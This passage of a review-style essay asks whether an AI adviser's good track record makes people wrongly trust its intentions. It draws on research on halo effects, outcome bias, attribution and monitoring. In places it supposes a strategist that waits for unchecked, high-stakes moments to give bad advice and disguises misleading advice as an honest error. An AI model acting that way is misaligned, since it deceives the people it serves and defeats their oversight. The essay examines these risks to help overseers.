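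McElroy then ran his own experiment with 164 students, who worked in groups that acted as companies building mock spacecraft. He told each group, at random, that it had done well or badly. The groups told they had done well had in fact built about as many craft as the others and lost slightly more imaginary money. Their members nonetheless rated one another as more able and their groups as more cohesive. They also rated their leaders higher on consideration, roughly how well a leader looks after the people under them (30.93 against 27.77). By a rough conversion from his test statistics, the good news raised ratings of leaders' consideration by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, nearly as much as it raised ratings of members' ability (about 0.75).

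The result hardly changed ratings of communication, contrary to what Staw had found, or satisfaction with the work itself. It had a larger effect on ratings of the leader's consideration in groups whose members felt less part of a joint effort. If that pattern is general, someone who knows her AI adviser only through its recommendations may be more easily misled by its success into thinking it considerate.

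These students may have been reasoning sensibly. They didn't know the results were false, and if considerate leaders really do get better work out of people, a good result is some evidence of consideration. This kind of experiment can't distinguish that inference from a halo effect. The leader could likewise argue that loyal systems give better advice, but she would be relying on a belief about training that her strategist's record can't confirm.

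Moody pooled 43 independent samples from 28 studies of this type, with 4,013 participants. She measured the gap in standard deviations (*d*) between the ratings given by raters who heard good news and by those who heard bad news. The overall gap was .65, so the average rater who heard good news gave a higher rating than about 74% of those who heard bad news.

| Condition | Samples | Effect (*d*) |
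|---|---|---|
| All studies | 43 | .65 |
| General evaluations | 22 | .98 |
| Reports of specific behaviour | 36 | .52 |
| Raters judged a leader | 27 | .52 |
| Raters judged a group | 19 | .86 |
| Raters had no training against the bias | 37 | .70 |
| Raters had some training | 6 | .30 |

The bias was almost twice as large for general evaluations as for reports of what people did. Those reports were still biased, since good or bad news also shifted how often raters claimed to have seen events that never happened (.50). A judgment that an adviser is loyal is about as general as an evaluation can be. The leader would find it hard to replace that judgment with a count of specific acts, because no act in the record bears on the adviser's loyalty.

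Several factors made no reliable difference to the bias, including a delay before the rating and whether the rater had taken part in the work or only watched. Training seemed to reduce the bias, but with six samples, the remaining bias could be anywhere from slightly below zero to .67.

Politeness toward the experimenter doesn't explain the students' bias, because the bias also appeared when raters were given no result to agree with. In *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect*, Martell, Guzzo and Willis (1995) had raters watch a work group and form their own view of how well it had done. A more serious limitation is that every participant in Moody's analysis was an undergraduate in a laboratory. Nearly all of them judged strangers, and they mostly rated leadership and teamwork. McElroy's consideration scale is the measure closest to benevolence, but a leader can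 treat people kindly while serving someone else's interests.

### Credit for good luck

Unlike the invented results in the performance-cue studies, real results may owe a lot to luck, and people give credit for luck too. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and monetary gambles to students and told them how each had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. Yet when the same decision turned out well, they rated the thinking as better or the decision maker as more competent, or were more willing to let that person decide for them, depending on the study.

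This last measure is close to trust as Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define it, because someone who lets another person decide accepts being vulnerable to them. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first of the five experiments with 692 participants instead of the original 20, and found a bias in the same direction.

Unlike those students, the leader has not had time to check everything her strategist analysed, so a good outcome is evidence that its analysis was sound. But outcome bias would make her give the strategist more credit than that evidence supports. Suppose the strategist told her that calling the neighbour's bluff had a 60% chance of working, her staff agreed, and it worked. She has learned very little about the strategist, but she will probably feel that it has proved itself.

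Outcomes can also affect moral judgments directly. Lewis and Simmons (2020) note in *Prospective Outcome Bias* that earlier researchers also found outcome bias in judgments about ethics. If the strategist left an awkward fact out of a briefing, the leader might excuse the omission more readily if the plan succeeded than if it failed. This would be especially unfortunate because the omission might be the only evidence in the record about the strategist's honesty.

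### When the abler party seems colder

A large body of research suggests the opposite of a halo effect. *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment* (Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues, 2005) reports four studies that found, on the whole, a negative relation between judgments of competence and warmth. In the basic design, as Kervyn and colleagues describe it, participants read about two people or two groups, one very competent and the other very incompetent, with ambiguous information about the warmth of both. They rated the competent one as colder. When the researchers varied warmth instead, participants rated the warmer one as less competent. Psychologists call this pattern compensation.

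The result is surprising because, in a pretest, people who judged a described behaviour to be competent also tended to judge it somewhat warm. Comparing the two targets apparently reversed this tendency.

A later experiment by Kervyn and colleagues suggests that people even expect such a trade-off. They described two groups, Blue and Green, to 79 students. Some students read that one group was competent and cold and the other was warm and incompetent. The rest read that one group was both competent and warm and the other was neither. On a scale from −4 to 4, the competent group scored 2.89 for competence when it was cold but only 1.99 when it was warm, although the accounts of its competence were equally favourable. An AI strategist working alongside friendly generals might therefore seem more brilliant if it were brusque than if it were friendly too.

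Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt argue in *The complexity of relations between dimensions of social perception* (2019) that whether a halo or compensation appears depends on the comparison people are making. They asked participants to rate photographs of faces for intelligence and warmth. In one study, participants rated all the faces on one quality before starting on the other, so they were comparing faces with each other. Faces that seemed more intelligent also seemed warmer. In the other study, participants rated each face on both qualities before moving to the next, which encouraged them to consider whether the face was more clever or more kind. In that study, faces that seemed more intelligent tended to seem less warm.

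The performance-cue studies fit this account. Moody included only comparisons between separate sets of raters, so the people who heard of a success weren't weighing it against a failure elsewhere. A leader who deals with her AI strategist on its own, one recommendation after another, is in a similar position, so a halo is more likely than compensation. If she compares the strategist's advice with her chief of staff's, she may come to see the strategist as brilliant but cold and the chief of staff as less brilliant but devoted. The order in which her office has her rate advisers could also matter. Scoring every adviser for skill and then every adviser for loyalty would favour a halo, while scoring both qualities for one adviser at a time would favour compensation.

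Compensation would protect her from carry-over, but it isn't good judgment either, because it would lead her to doubt an honest strategist and trust a disloyal general without any evidence about their intentions.

Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt cite two findings that make these predictions less certain. One is an "innuendo effect", in which people who learn about only one of the two qualities assume the opposite about the other. A briefing that praised only the strategist's results might then make the leader suspicious, even without a general present. The other comes from experiments in which compensation appeared only when people thought the difference in status between two groups was legitimate and the groups weren't in conflict. Those participants were rating their own group against another, so the finding applies more to a general who compares officers with the machine than to the leader.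 The performance-cue studies more closely match the case of a single adviser with a run of good results, and their average effect is fairly large, so a halo is the more likely outcome, though not a certain one.

### Cold is not the same as disloyal

The two lines of research also measure different things. Kervyn and colleagues measured warmth by asking whether each group was caring, sociable, unfriendly or insensitive, but not whether it was honest. A leader could find her strategist cold and still be convinced that it would never deceive her.

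Landy, Piazza and Goodwin, in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart* (2016), argue that the idea of "warmth" treats sociability and morality as one trait. They had more than 900 people rate acquaintances on eighteen traits, and the ratings formed three clusters, for morality, sociability and competence. Morality correlated about .55 with competence but less than .30 with sociability. People who seemed capable therefore also tended to seem honest and principled, whether or not they seemed sociable. These correlations have the same weaknesses as Thorndike's, but they suggest that compensation in ratings of warmth needn't extend to ratings of honesty, in which case compensation protects the leader less than it first appears to.

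Morality in this sense also differs from benevolence, because the traits on Landy and colleagues' list, such as honest, fair and principled, mostly describe integrity. The allied liaison officer who never lies but works for his own government would score well on all of them. None of these studies tested whether an adviser would serve the person advised when doing so conflicted with another aim, so applying their findings to an AI strategist's loyalty requires a further inference.

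### Judging skill when the character is known

People generally believe that they can judge skill and character separately. Stellar and Willer, in *Unethical and Inept?* (2018), asked 98 adults whether various facts about a man were relevant to judging how good he was at his job. In one example a doctor had cheated on his wife, and in another a waiter had shoplifted. About 82% said the moral information was irrelevant in every case.

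However, people used such information when Stellar and Willer gave it to them. Students rated a researcher, a banker and a teacher before and after learning about their private lives. On an eleven-point scale, news of a misdeed lowered expectations of how well a man would do his job by more than a point, while news of a good deed raised them by about a third of a point. In another study, students thought a man who had cheated on a laboratory task was less capable than one who hadn't, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much the students liked him.

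This influence runs from character to skill, the reverse of the leader's problem, so it isn't direct evidence that impressions of skill carry over to character. But it shows that people can sincerely believe the two are separate and still not judge them separately. Like the 82%, a leader who says "I know it's clever, and whether it's loyal is another matter" may believe this and still let one judgment influence the other.

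Stellar and Willer also doubt that a halo is the whole explanation. A halo should affect all qualities about equally, but people marked the cheat down more on social tasks, such as working in a team, than on solitary ones, such as writing papers. Stellar and Willer think people take wrongdoing as a sign of poor social intelligence, which makes the wrongdoer seem less competent. When they described wrongdoers as highly socially intelligent, the penalty to perceived competence disappeared. In everyday life this penalty probably gives people some protection, since an unethical adviser tends to seem incompetent too. But a strategist that handles people well might keep its reputation for skill even after being caught in a lie.

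Landy and colleagues looked at how much competence improves people's overall impression of someone whose character they already know. In one study, 640 people read about characters who were pursuing either moral or immoral goals. About half also learned whether the characters were competent, and the rest learned whether they were sociable. In the competence group, being competent improved the impression of a character with moral goals by 1.63 standard deviations, and of one with immoral goals by only .14. This makes sense, because skill makes a person more likely to achieve their goals, whatever they are. They cite a finding by Peeters that people want their friends to be capable and their enemies not to be, but want both to be trustworthy.

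So people do understand that skill is good only when it serves good aims, but they seem to apply this best when someone spells out the aims. In another of Landy and colleagues' studies, participants saw only pairs of adjectives, such as "dishonest" and "skillful", with no information about what the skill was for. Competence still improved impressions of immoral people by 1.20 standard deviations, nearly two thirds of the 1.88 improvement for moral people. The two studies used different designs, so their effects aren't directly comparable.

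The leader knows less than either set of participants, because nobody has told her what her strategist is trying to achieve. She has to assume something about its aims, and if Landy and colleagues are right, her assumption will determine how much each success impresses her. If she assumes good faith, each success will raise her overall opinion of the strategist, and a halo effect could then make her more certain of its good faith, although she has learned nothing about its aims. If she suspects it from the start, the same ten successes should do little for its standing. They might even damage it, since an earlier study by Wojciszke and colleagues found that people thought worst of those with immoral goals when they were also highly competent. Landy and colleagues criticise that study because its competent characters also succeeded, so competence and results were mixed together, as they are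 in the leader's record.

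## How people infer motives from good service

The leader could also come to believe her strategist is loyal by reasoning about why it has helped her. It has helped her ten times, and the obvious explanation is that it wants to. Unlike the halo effect, this reasoning is an argument she could put to her staff. They could answer it by naming another cause that would have produced the same ten recommendations.

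Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, compare inferring a person's disposition from their behaviour to watching a balloon rise on a windy day. An observer can't tell from the rise alone whether the balloon contains helium, because the wind might have lifted it anyway. Under the discounting principle, which the psychologist Harold Kelley set out in 1967, observers should give a cause less weight when another plausible cause is present. People often break this rule when they judge each other. The correspondence bias is their tendency to infer a lasting disposition from behaviour that the person's situation fully explains.

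In the best-known demonstration, Jones and Harris (1967) showed students essays for or against Fidel Castro. Some students heard that the writer had chosen the side freely, and others that a debate coach had assigned it. Jones and Harris expected the second group to infer nothing about the writer's opinions. These students did give the essay much less weight than the first group did, but they still tended to think that the writer believed what he had written.

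### What else could explain ten good recommendations

In the leader's case, there are at least three explanations for the good advice besides loyalty. The strategist may advise her well because its training rewarded success, because her staff check its work and would catch bad advice, or because it is following a longer plan that requires her trust. Any one of these would be enough to produce the ten successes, so if she discounted properly, she would be neither more nor less confident in its loyalty than she was before them.

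The advice would turn bad at a different point under each explanation, so it matters which is right. If the advice has been good because her staff check it, the danger comes with the eleventh recommendation, which they have no time to examine. A strategist with a longer plan would wait to give bad advice until the stakes were high enough. An adviser that simply pursues success would serve her for as long as success in her crisis meant what it had meant in training.

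Theories of attribution, which describe how people explain behaviour, separate forces outside a person from dispositions inside. Training is hard to classify this way because it is an outside force that changes the system itself. A writer, by contrast, can obey a debate coach's order and keep his own opinions. Training might have made the strategist loyal, or it might have left it with an inclination to do whatever training rewarded. "It helps her because its makers trained it to" is true either way. Gilbert and Malone similarly criticise studies that ask whether the person or the situation caused an act, which they liken to asking whether a golf ball rolled because it was round or because someone tapped it with a putter. So an aide who tells the leader that the strategist is "only doing what it was trained to do" has not yet offered an alternative explanation to loyalty. To do that, the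 aide would have to say what other inclination the training might have produced.

### Why the other causes escape notice

Gilbert and Malone attribute the correspondence bias to four separate failures. Their evidence comes from people judging other people, but each failure probably has a counterpart when people judge an AI adviser.

Observers may not know about the situation, especially if the pressure lies in the past or in another place, as an AI's training does on both counts. They can also know the situation but misjudge how the other party sees it. A senator who gives a pro-choice speech to a women's organisation may be pandering, but if she wrongly believes that her audience consists of Catholic priests, the speech reflects her convictions. Similarly, her staff's checks can explain the strategist's good conduct only if the strategist expected them. If it did not, its good advice is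 stronger evidence of good motives.

People may also underestimate how strongly a situation affects behaviour, partly because they go by what they imagine they would do. When Sherman asked students whether they would agree to write an essay against their own views, nearly three quarters said no, but in actual experiments most people comply. The leader is probably even worse at imagining how training affects a machine, since she has never undergone anything like it.

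The third failure comes from knowing about the situation. Someone who expects a hostage to denounce his country under threat may hear a mild statement as a fierce one, and then decide that the threat alone can't explain its fierceness. A leader who knows that the strategist's makers trained it to be helpful might likewise find a routine recommendation remarkably considerate, and conclude that training alone can't explain it.

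Finally, people may fail to correct a first impression. They seem to infer a disposition quickly and with little effort, and only afterwards make allowance for the situation, which takes attention. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull showed observers a silent video of a nervous woman, with subtitles indicating that she was discussing either her sexual fantasies or her hobbies. Observers who had nothing else to do made allowance for the embarrassing topic. Those who had to memorise words as they watched rated her as an anxious person whatever the topic, even when the words were the topics themselves. A leader with two brigades at the border and a few hours until dawn has far more on her mind, so she might attribute good recommendations to the strategist's goodwill even if she knew that her staff had checked the first ten.

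This last failure can also produce the opposite error. Krull found that observers who want to understand a situation, rather than the person in it, begin by drawing an inference about the situation. When they are distracted, they attribute too much to it. So a leader who was thinking only about the neighbouring state might explain her ten successes by a weak opponent and conclude nothing about the strategist. She is more likely to misread the strategist's motives if she has begun to wonder what it is like.

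### When people credit the constraint

In some experiments people discount readily, and sometimes too much. Pfeffer's *To Build Trust, Cut Down on Surveillance* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Lloyd Strickland had participants supervise two subordinates who were secretly working for him. He chose at random which one each participant would watch more closely. The subordinates did similar work, but participants had more trust in the one they had watched less closely. When they could choose whom to watch more closely during a second task, they chose the same person they had watched more in the first.

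The supervisors were partly right, because good work by someone nobody is watching is better evidence of honesty than good work under supervision. But they had no grounds for thinking the closely watched subordinate less honest than they would have thought him at the start. Gilbert and Malone count this as an error in the opposite direction from the usual one. Pfeffer points out that the error also sustains itself, since a boss who is always watching gives the worker no chance to prove himself trustworthy. Similarly, a leader whose staff vet everything the strategist produces can't learn from the results how it would advise her unvetted. She may also start to distrust it only because her staff have been vetting it.

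Malhotra and Murnighan found in 2002 that contracts can have a similar effect. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they gave one player $8 to keep or pass to a second player. Passing it tripled the money to $24, and the second player could either split it evenly or keep $20 and return $4. Passing the money therefore pays on average only if the second player is more likely than not to split it. Pairs played four rounds. Some first players heard that the second player had chosen a binding contract, then heard after two rounds that the second player had rejected it. These players passed the money every time under the contract, but only about 40% of the time after it ended. Players who never had a contract passed the money about 86% of the time at first and showed no such drop in the third round.

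Two rounds of cooperation under contract had evidently done little to convince the first players that their partners were trustworthy. The drop probably overstates this, though, because a partner who turns down a contract after using one looks as if he is planning something. If the leader's trust worked the same way, it would fall sharply at the eleventh recommendation, the first that her staff can't check.

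Malhotra and Lumineau (2011), in *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, studied contracts in 102 disputes between firms and measured trust in the other firm's competence separately from trust in its goodwill. Clauses designed to control the other party were associated with more trust in its competence and less in its goodwill, the opposite of what we would see if trust in competence carried over to goodwill. Similarly, a leader who keeps her AI strategist under strict control might grow more confident in its work while giving it little credit for meaning well.

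Suspicion seems to be more effective than any of these constraints. Fein, Hilton and Miller reported three experiments on suspicion in 1990. Participants who learned that a man was acting on instructions showed the usual correspondence bias. Participants resisted the bias if they had grounds to suspect that he was trying to ingratiate himself, in the first experiment, or to get out of a job he didn't want, in the second. The third experiment ruled out the possibility that suspicion had simply made people unwilling to judge anyone's character.

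An instruction explains why someone acted but gives an observer no second motive to consider. An observer who sees a possible ulterior motive has to choose between two accounts of what the person wanted. If people judge machines in the same way, telling the leader that engineers trained her strategist to give sound advice would do little to make her suspend judgment. She would be more likely to do so if she learned that the strategist's maker hopes to sell her air defences.

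### When observed good conduct passes for good character

Despite these findings, *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) gives reason to think that a leader can be at risk even when she knows her staff check the strategist. In its second study, 84 people in Singapore played at least 14 rounds of a game with the same partner. In each round, the first player could keep six Singapore dollars or pass them to the partner, which tripled the money. The partner could then split the $18 evenly or keep it all. The first player had a 40% chance of learning after the round what the partner had done. Both players knew in advance whether this would happen, so a partner who wanted to cheat knew when it was safe. The first and third studies used similar games.

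| | Partner returned money, watched | Partner returned money, unwatched | First player passed money, watched | First player passed money, unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 88% | 35% | 94% | 83% |
| Second study | 82% | 23% | 75% | 57% |
| Third study | 85% | 34% | 68% | 47% |

(The figures come from the pairs who knew in advance which rounds were watched and who had no extra help. In the first study, a partner counts as returning money if he gave back more than he had received from the first player.)

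Partners behaved very differently when unwatched, and first players only partly allowed for this. In the second study, passing money paid off only if partners split it at least two-thirds of the time. In unwatched rounds, partners did so less than a quarter of the time, and first players who passed their $6 lost about half of it on average. First players rated their trust in their partner almost the same in unwatched rounds (4.40 on a scale from 1 to 7) as in watched ones (4.44).

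The first players seem to have overestimated their partners, not just passed money to avoid offending someone they would meet again. Schweitzer and colleagues asked another group to predict what the partner would do and paid them for correct guesses. In unwatched rounds, these players guessed wrong 45% of the time, and 83% of their mistakes were too optimistic. Having to predict didn't make them more careful. In the third study, some first players could see a full table of what other pairs had done, including how partners behaved when nobody was watching. They passed money in unwatched rounds just as often as the rest.

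A small rise in the first players' trust was justified, because a partner who returns money under observation has shown that he isn't someone who cheats even when watched. In a fourth study, 117 people only imagined playing, and their estimate of the chance that a partner would return money unobserved rose from 41% to 49% after three good rounds. Only 15% of them called such a partner very trustworthy in general. People seem to infer good character from good conduct gradually, and the inference does harm when someone has to act on it with no check in place.

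Schweitzer and colleagues suggest why their participants discounted so much less than those in the earlier experiments. Malhotra and Murnighan's contract left the second player no choice, so it was the obvious explanation for the cooperation. Strickland's supervisors had two subordinates with equal output who differed only in how much they were watched. In the leader's case, her staff's checks make bad advice risky for the strategist but not impossible, and she has no second, unchecked strategist for comparison. Her position is closer to that of the first players in Singapore, and the eleventh recommendation corresponds to their unwatched round.

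### Why one lie outweighs many honest acts

People do have some protection, because they don't give all evidence about others equal weight. In the late 1980s, the psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston proposed that people weigh an act by how well it separates one kind of person from another. A poor chess player can't beat a grandmaster just by wanting to, so a single win is strong evidence of ability, while a single loss is weak evidence of inability because good players have bad days. For honesty, bad acts are more informative than good ones. Dishonest people tell the truth most of the time, whenever it suits them or does them no harm, so a deliberate lie distinguishes them from honest people far better than a true statement does.

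The Singapore players showed this asymmetry in the second study. The chance that a first player would trust her partner in an unwatched round was 4.3 percentage points higher for each time she had seen him return money and 16.7 points lower for each time she had seen him keep it, so one betrayal offset about four honest returns. Players who had seen two or more betrayals never again predicted that the partner would return the money.

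If the leader judged her strategist in this way, ten successes would persuade her of its skill but barely change her view of its integrity. In principle she needs this asymmetry, and probability theory supports it, because honest conduct has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if a dishonest adviser would have acted the same way.

However, it would protect her only against an adviser that slips, and a skilled, patient one would take care not to. The Singapore players also gave good conduct some weight, though less than they gave betrayals. If each honest return kept adding 4.3 points, ten would outweigh two betrayals.

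A lapse in honesty may also look like a mistake. In 2004, Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks found that an apology repairs trust better than a denial after an apparent failure of competence, while a denial works better after an apparent failure of integrity. This fits the asymmetry, because people forgive an admitted mistake but take an admitted lie as proof of dishonesty. An adviser caught giving misleading advice therefore does best to call it an error of analysis and apologise. If the leader accepts the explanation, she will slightly lower her opinion of its skill, which is very high after ten successes, but not her opinion of its honesty.

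People also treat integrity and benevolence differently. They expect an adviser to tell the truth and give it little credit for doing so, but a recommendation that ends a crisis looks more like a favour. The leader might be rightly unimpressed that the strategist has never been caught lying, yet feel certain that it is on her side because it has done so much for her. No experiment described here tested this directly, but it is a plausible way for carry-over to affect someone who is careful about honesty.

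### When nothing prompts a second explanation

The leader is most likely to make this inference without questioning it when she sees no other cause for the good service. An AI strategist is trained before she meets it, and if her staff check its work in another building, she sees only the recommendations that passed. A debate coach standing beside the essay writer would be much harder to overlook.

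The lack of a visible conflict of interest matters at least as much. In experiments by Fein, Hilton and Miller, suspicion protected people because they could easily imagine why a man would flatter someone or avoid a job. The leader can just as easily imagine what an ambitious general might want. But a machine with no salary, career or constituency can look disinterested just because she can't think of anything it would gain. She could more easily understand a commercial motive on its maker's part, but she would have to know about it first.

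Success also makes people grateful. Schweitzer and colleagues cite earlier research showing that emotions can strongly affect how much people trust each other. Gratitude is a likely example, because people usually feel it toward someone who meant to help them. A leader who feels grateful to her AI strategist has already assumed that it meant to help her. Her gratitude will be strongest just after a crisis has ended well. An aide who asks then whether something other than goodwill explains the good advice will sound as if he is disparaging a colleague who has just prevented a war.

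## What experiments with AI advisers have found

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged other people, and a leader might be more careful with a machine. To find out whether an AI's skill makes people think better of its intentions, researchers need to vary only how skilled it appears, assign people to the versions at random, and ask whether they think it has their interests at heart. Such experiments are hard to find. Researchers more often ask people for all their opinions of an AI at once, which shows how those opinions are correlated but not whether one causes another.

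### Opinions that go together

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao and colleagues ran an experiment and compared opinions. In July 2026, they showed 270 American Reddit users a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant's panel beside it. The panel only summarised the post for a random half of the participants, but also tagged the topic and checked the facts for the rest. Independently of this, about half of the participants saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output. Everyone then rated how intelligent and humanlike the assistant seemed, along with its ability, integrity and benevolence.

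| | Average rating (1 to 7) | Link with seeming intelligent | Further link with seeming like a person | Effect of showing three functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 5.40 | .651 | .015 | .111 |
| Integrity | 4.81 | .493 | .071 | .090 |
| Benevolence | 4.14 | .364 | .335 | .040 |

The last three columns contain standardised coefficients, which can be read much like correlations. All three links with intelligence are statistically significant, as is the link between seeming like a person and benevolence. None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant.

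People who thought the assistant more intelligent also thought it more honest and more concerned for their interests. As with the workplace ratings, carry-over is only one possible explanation. For example, people who assume that an assistant means well may be more likely to think it intelligent.

The last column comes from random assignment, but it provides little evidence for or against carry-over, because the extra functions hardly changed how intelligent the assistant seemed. That effect was .128, and it was no longer significant once Mao and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. If the whole link between intelligence and benevolence (about .50) were causal, including the part that runs through seeming like a person, the extra functions should have raised benevolence by about .06. The margin of error was roughly twice that, so the observed .040 fits full carry-over about as well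 as it fits none. A longer list of functions is also a poor substitute for a track record, since nobody saw the assistant turn out to be right.

The average ratings are better evidence that people keep the three judgments partly separate. Participants agreed that the assistant was capable but were close to neutral on whether it had their interests in mind. This gap of a point and a quarter would not exist if judgments of skill carried over completely to judgments of intent. Some of the gap may come from the wording, because it's easier to agree that a panel can analyse a post than that it cares about the reader. A neutral answer after one short page may also only mean "I don't know".

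The link between benevolence and seeming like a person could matter more for the leader than it did for these participants, who mostly didn't see the assistant as a person (2.61 out of 7). An AI strategist that has talked her through a long crisis might seem much more like a person to her.

### Operators and automatic plants

Earlier researchers on trust in machines had little reason to ask about intentions, because they studied machines such as pumps. In Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), operators ran a simulated plant and could control it automatically or by hand. Their trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even an error that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components.

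Operators also monitored automation less when they trusted it more. If the leader does the same, each success will make her less likely to look for evidence that she is wrong.

Muir and Moray also found that, as trust in a machine grew, it rested first on faith (roughly, confidence about situations the machine has not yet faced), then on dependability and finally on predictability. Later experiments have not supported this order. Lee and colleagues tried to replicate it in 2021 with a simulated pasteurising plant, and FORRT's index of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*. Two more experiments, published by 2022, found that dependability mattered first and that predictability and faith came later.

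The newer order is more worrying for the leader because it suggests that a good record can lead to faith, and she needs faith to accept an eleventh recommendation that nobody can check. But this is still faith in the machine's performance, and these experiments can't show whether people would also come to think the machine meant well.

### Advisers with good and bad records

A few researchers now measure trust in an AI's character separately from trust in its skill. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for example, has one scale for moral trust, with items such as integrity and goodwill, and another for performance trust. But its participants read an AI's verdict on whether they had behaved well, so the experiment is more about whether the AI sides with them than how often it is right.

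In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the researchers had the adviser argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Depending on the experiment and the group, participants either learned the right answer after each discussion or never did. At the end, they rated how likely it was that the adviser's errors were honest mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead.

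In the first experiment, 123 students learned the answers as they went. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the likelihood that the adviser had been told to mislead at 4.2 if it had been right on the first four questions, 4.9 if it had been right on half and 5.9 if it had been wrong on all of them. Two later experiments had similar results for participants who learned the answers. Participants got their advisers at random, so the better record must have made them think better of the AI's purpose.

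This still isn't carry-over, because the participants had good reason to think so. An adviser under instructions to mislead them would have given wrong answers, so each right answer was evidence that it had no such instructions. These questions were diagnostic cases, which the leader's ten successes may not have been. To test for carry-over, researchers could tell participants that the adviser had nothing to gain by misleading them on the first four questions, and see whether right answers to those questions still improved their view of its purpose.

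The ratings are also an imperfect measure of perceived benevolence. An adviser could have no instruction to mislead and still not care about the person it advises. Participants also gave the ratings only after the fifth question, on which even an adviser with a perfect record often argued for the wrong answer.

Participants' behavior on that fifth question resembles the leader's situation more closely. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser then argued for a wrong answer. Among students who had learned the answers along the way, an adviser that had been right on the first four questions persuaded 67% to abandon their correct answer, compared with 21% for an adviser that had been wrong on all four.

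These students could have trusted the adviser's knowledge of physics without believing that it meant well. Some had no conversation with it and saw only a one-line hint stating its answer. A good record still made them more likely to give in (25% against 6%). Jones and colleagues think that people may have learned how often the adviser's answer was right. If so, they relied on its skill alone, and that was enough to mislead two thirds of the students.

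The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, and participants again learned the answers. An AI adviser that had been right four times won 90% of the disagreements on the fifth question, and one that had been right twice won 55%. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to establish a difference. Participants noticed that the better human advisers made fewer errors but didn't rate them as more reliable. One possible reason is that people expect a machine to keep performing as it has so far. Another is that participants could see that the human advisers often didn't understand the answers they were defending.

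The AI advisers also won 83% of disagreements on the first question, before they had any record. A perfect record raised that only slightly, but in a later analysis that the researchers added to account for how often the advice was true, the share rose from 74% to 90%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with a lot of trust in an AI and mainly lose it when they see it fail. If trust in an AI's intentions works the same way, the problem is slightly different from carry-over. The leader may have assumed from the first day that the strategist was on her side, and the ten successes gave her no reason to reconsider.

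### Assuming that the machine wants what its user wants

Some direct evidence of such an assumption comes from *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025). In the study, 300 Americans made nine choices with small sums at stake, such as how much to bet or how much to give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI would choose for a human user in the same problems, and earned a bonus for each prediction close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

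On average, participants expected the AI to choose much as people did. Out of 100 tokens, they gave a stranger 27 and thought the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, 57% of participants cooperated. They predicted a 51% cooperation rate for the AI, but its actual rate was 10%. On a scale from 0 (the average prediction matched the average human choice) to 1 (it matched the AI's average choice), the nine problems scored between .08 and .20.

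Participants also expected the AI to share their own tastes. In eight of the nine problems, participants who chose 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would choose about 3.5 to 5 tokens more than others predicted. They were all predicting the same AI, so they couldn't all be right. The pattern also held for a problem they had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. People who used AI more often did no better. In a later experiment, people projected their tastes onto other people about as strongly, but they predicted other people's choices much more accurately.

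He and colleagues use a simple model to show how this assumption can harm users. A user's loss is the square of the distance between what the AI does and what the user would have wanted. Suppose a leader's appetite for risk is 10 units above average and the AI does what the average user would want. If she lets it decide, her loss is 100. But if she projects 40% of her extra appetite for risk onto the AI, she expects a distance of only 6 and a loss of 36, so she will hand over decisions she should have kept.

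The model also implies that a better AI can leave its user worse off. Suppose a user loses 100 by following a rule of thumb and notices only half of an AI's bias. If the bias is 21, he expects to lose about 110 by using the AI, so he doesn't. If its makers reduce the bias to 19, he expects to lose about 90. He now uses the AI whenever working out the problem himself would be worse for him than losing 90, but he actually loses 361 when he does.

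This experiment measured beliefs about fit, not loyalty. GPT-4o had instructions to act for a user but no information about that user's tastes, so it could not have tailored its choices to them. The participants also hadn't seen it succeed at anything. The assumption of fit could do more harm when an adviser has a track record. A leader who would rather give up a province than go to war might assume that her strategist weighs the two as she does, and ten successes in which no province was at stake would not correct her.

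### Shared reasons and permission to act

People could learn more about an adviser's values from its reasons than from its results. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan et al., 2026) tested how much people care about those reasons. In the study, 121 people in the United States and Britain first filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children, with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured, for reasons that fitted those values. Another recommended the same decision but appealed to a competing value. The third gave reasons that fitted the participant's values but recommended the opposite decision.

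When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask, they picked the one that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative from someone who cares about the same things. A simpler possibility is that some participants who seemed to choose an adviser that disagreed with their decision were choosing one that agreed with it. The researchers worked out the favoured decision from the questionnaire and didn't ask participants what they would do, and someone who values family most might still want to take the promotion.

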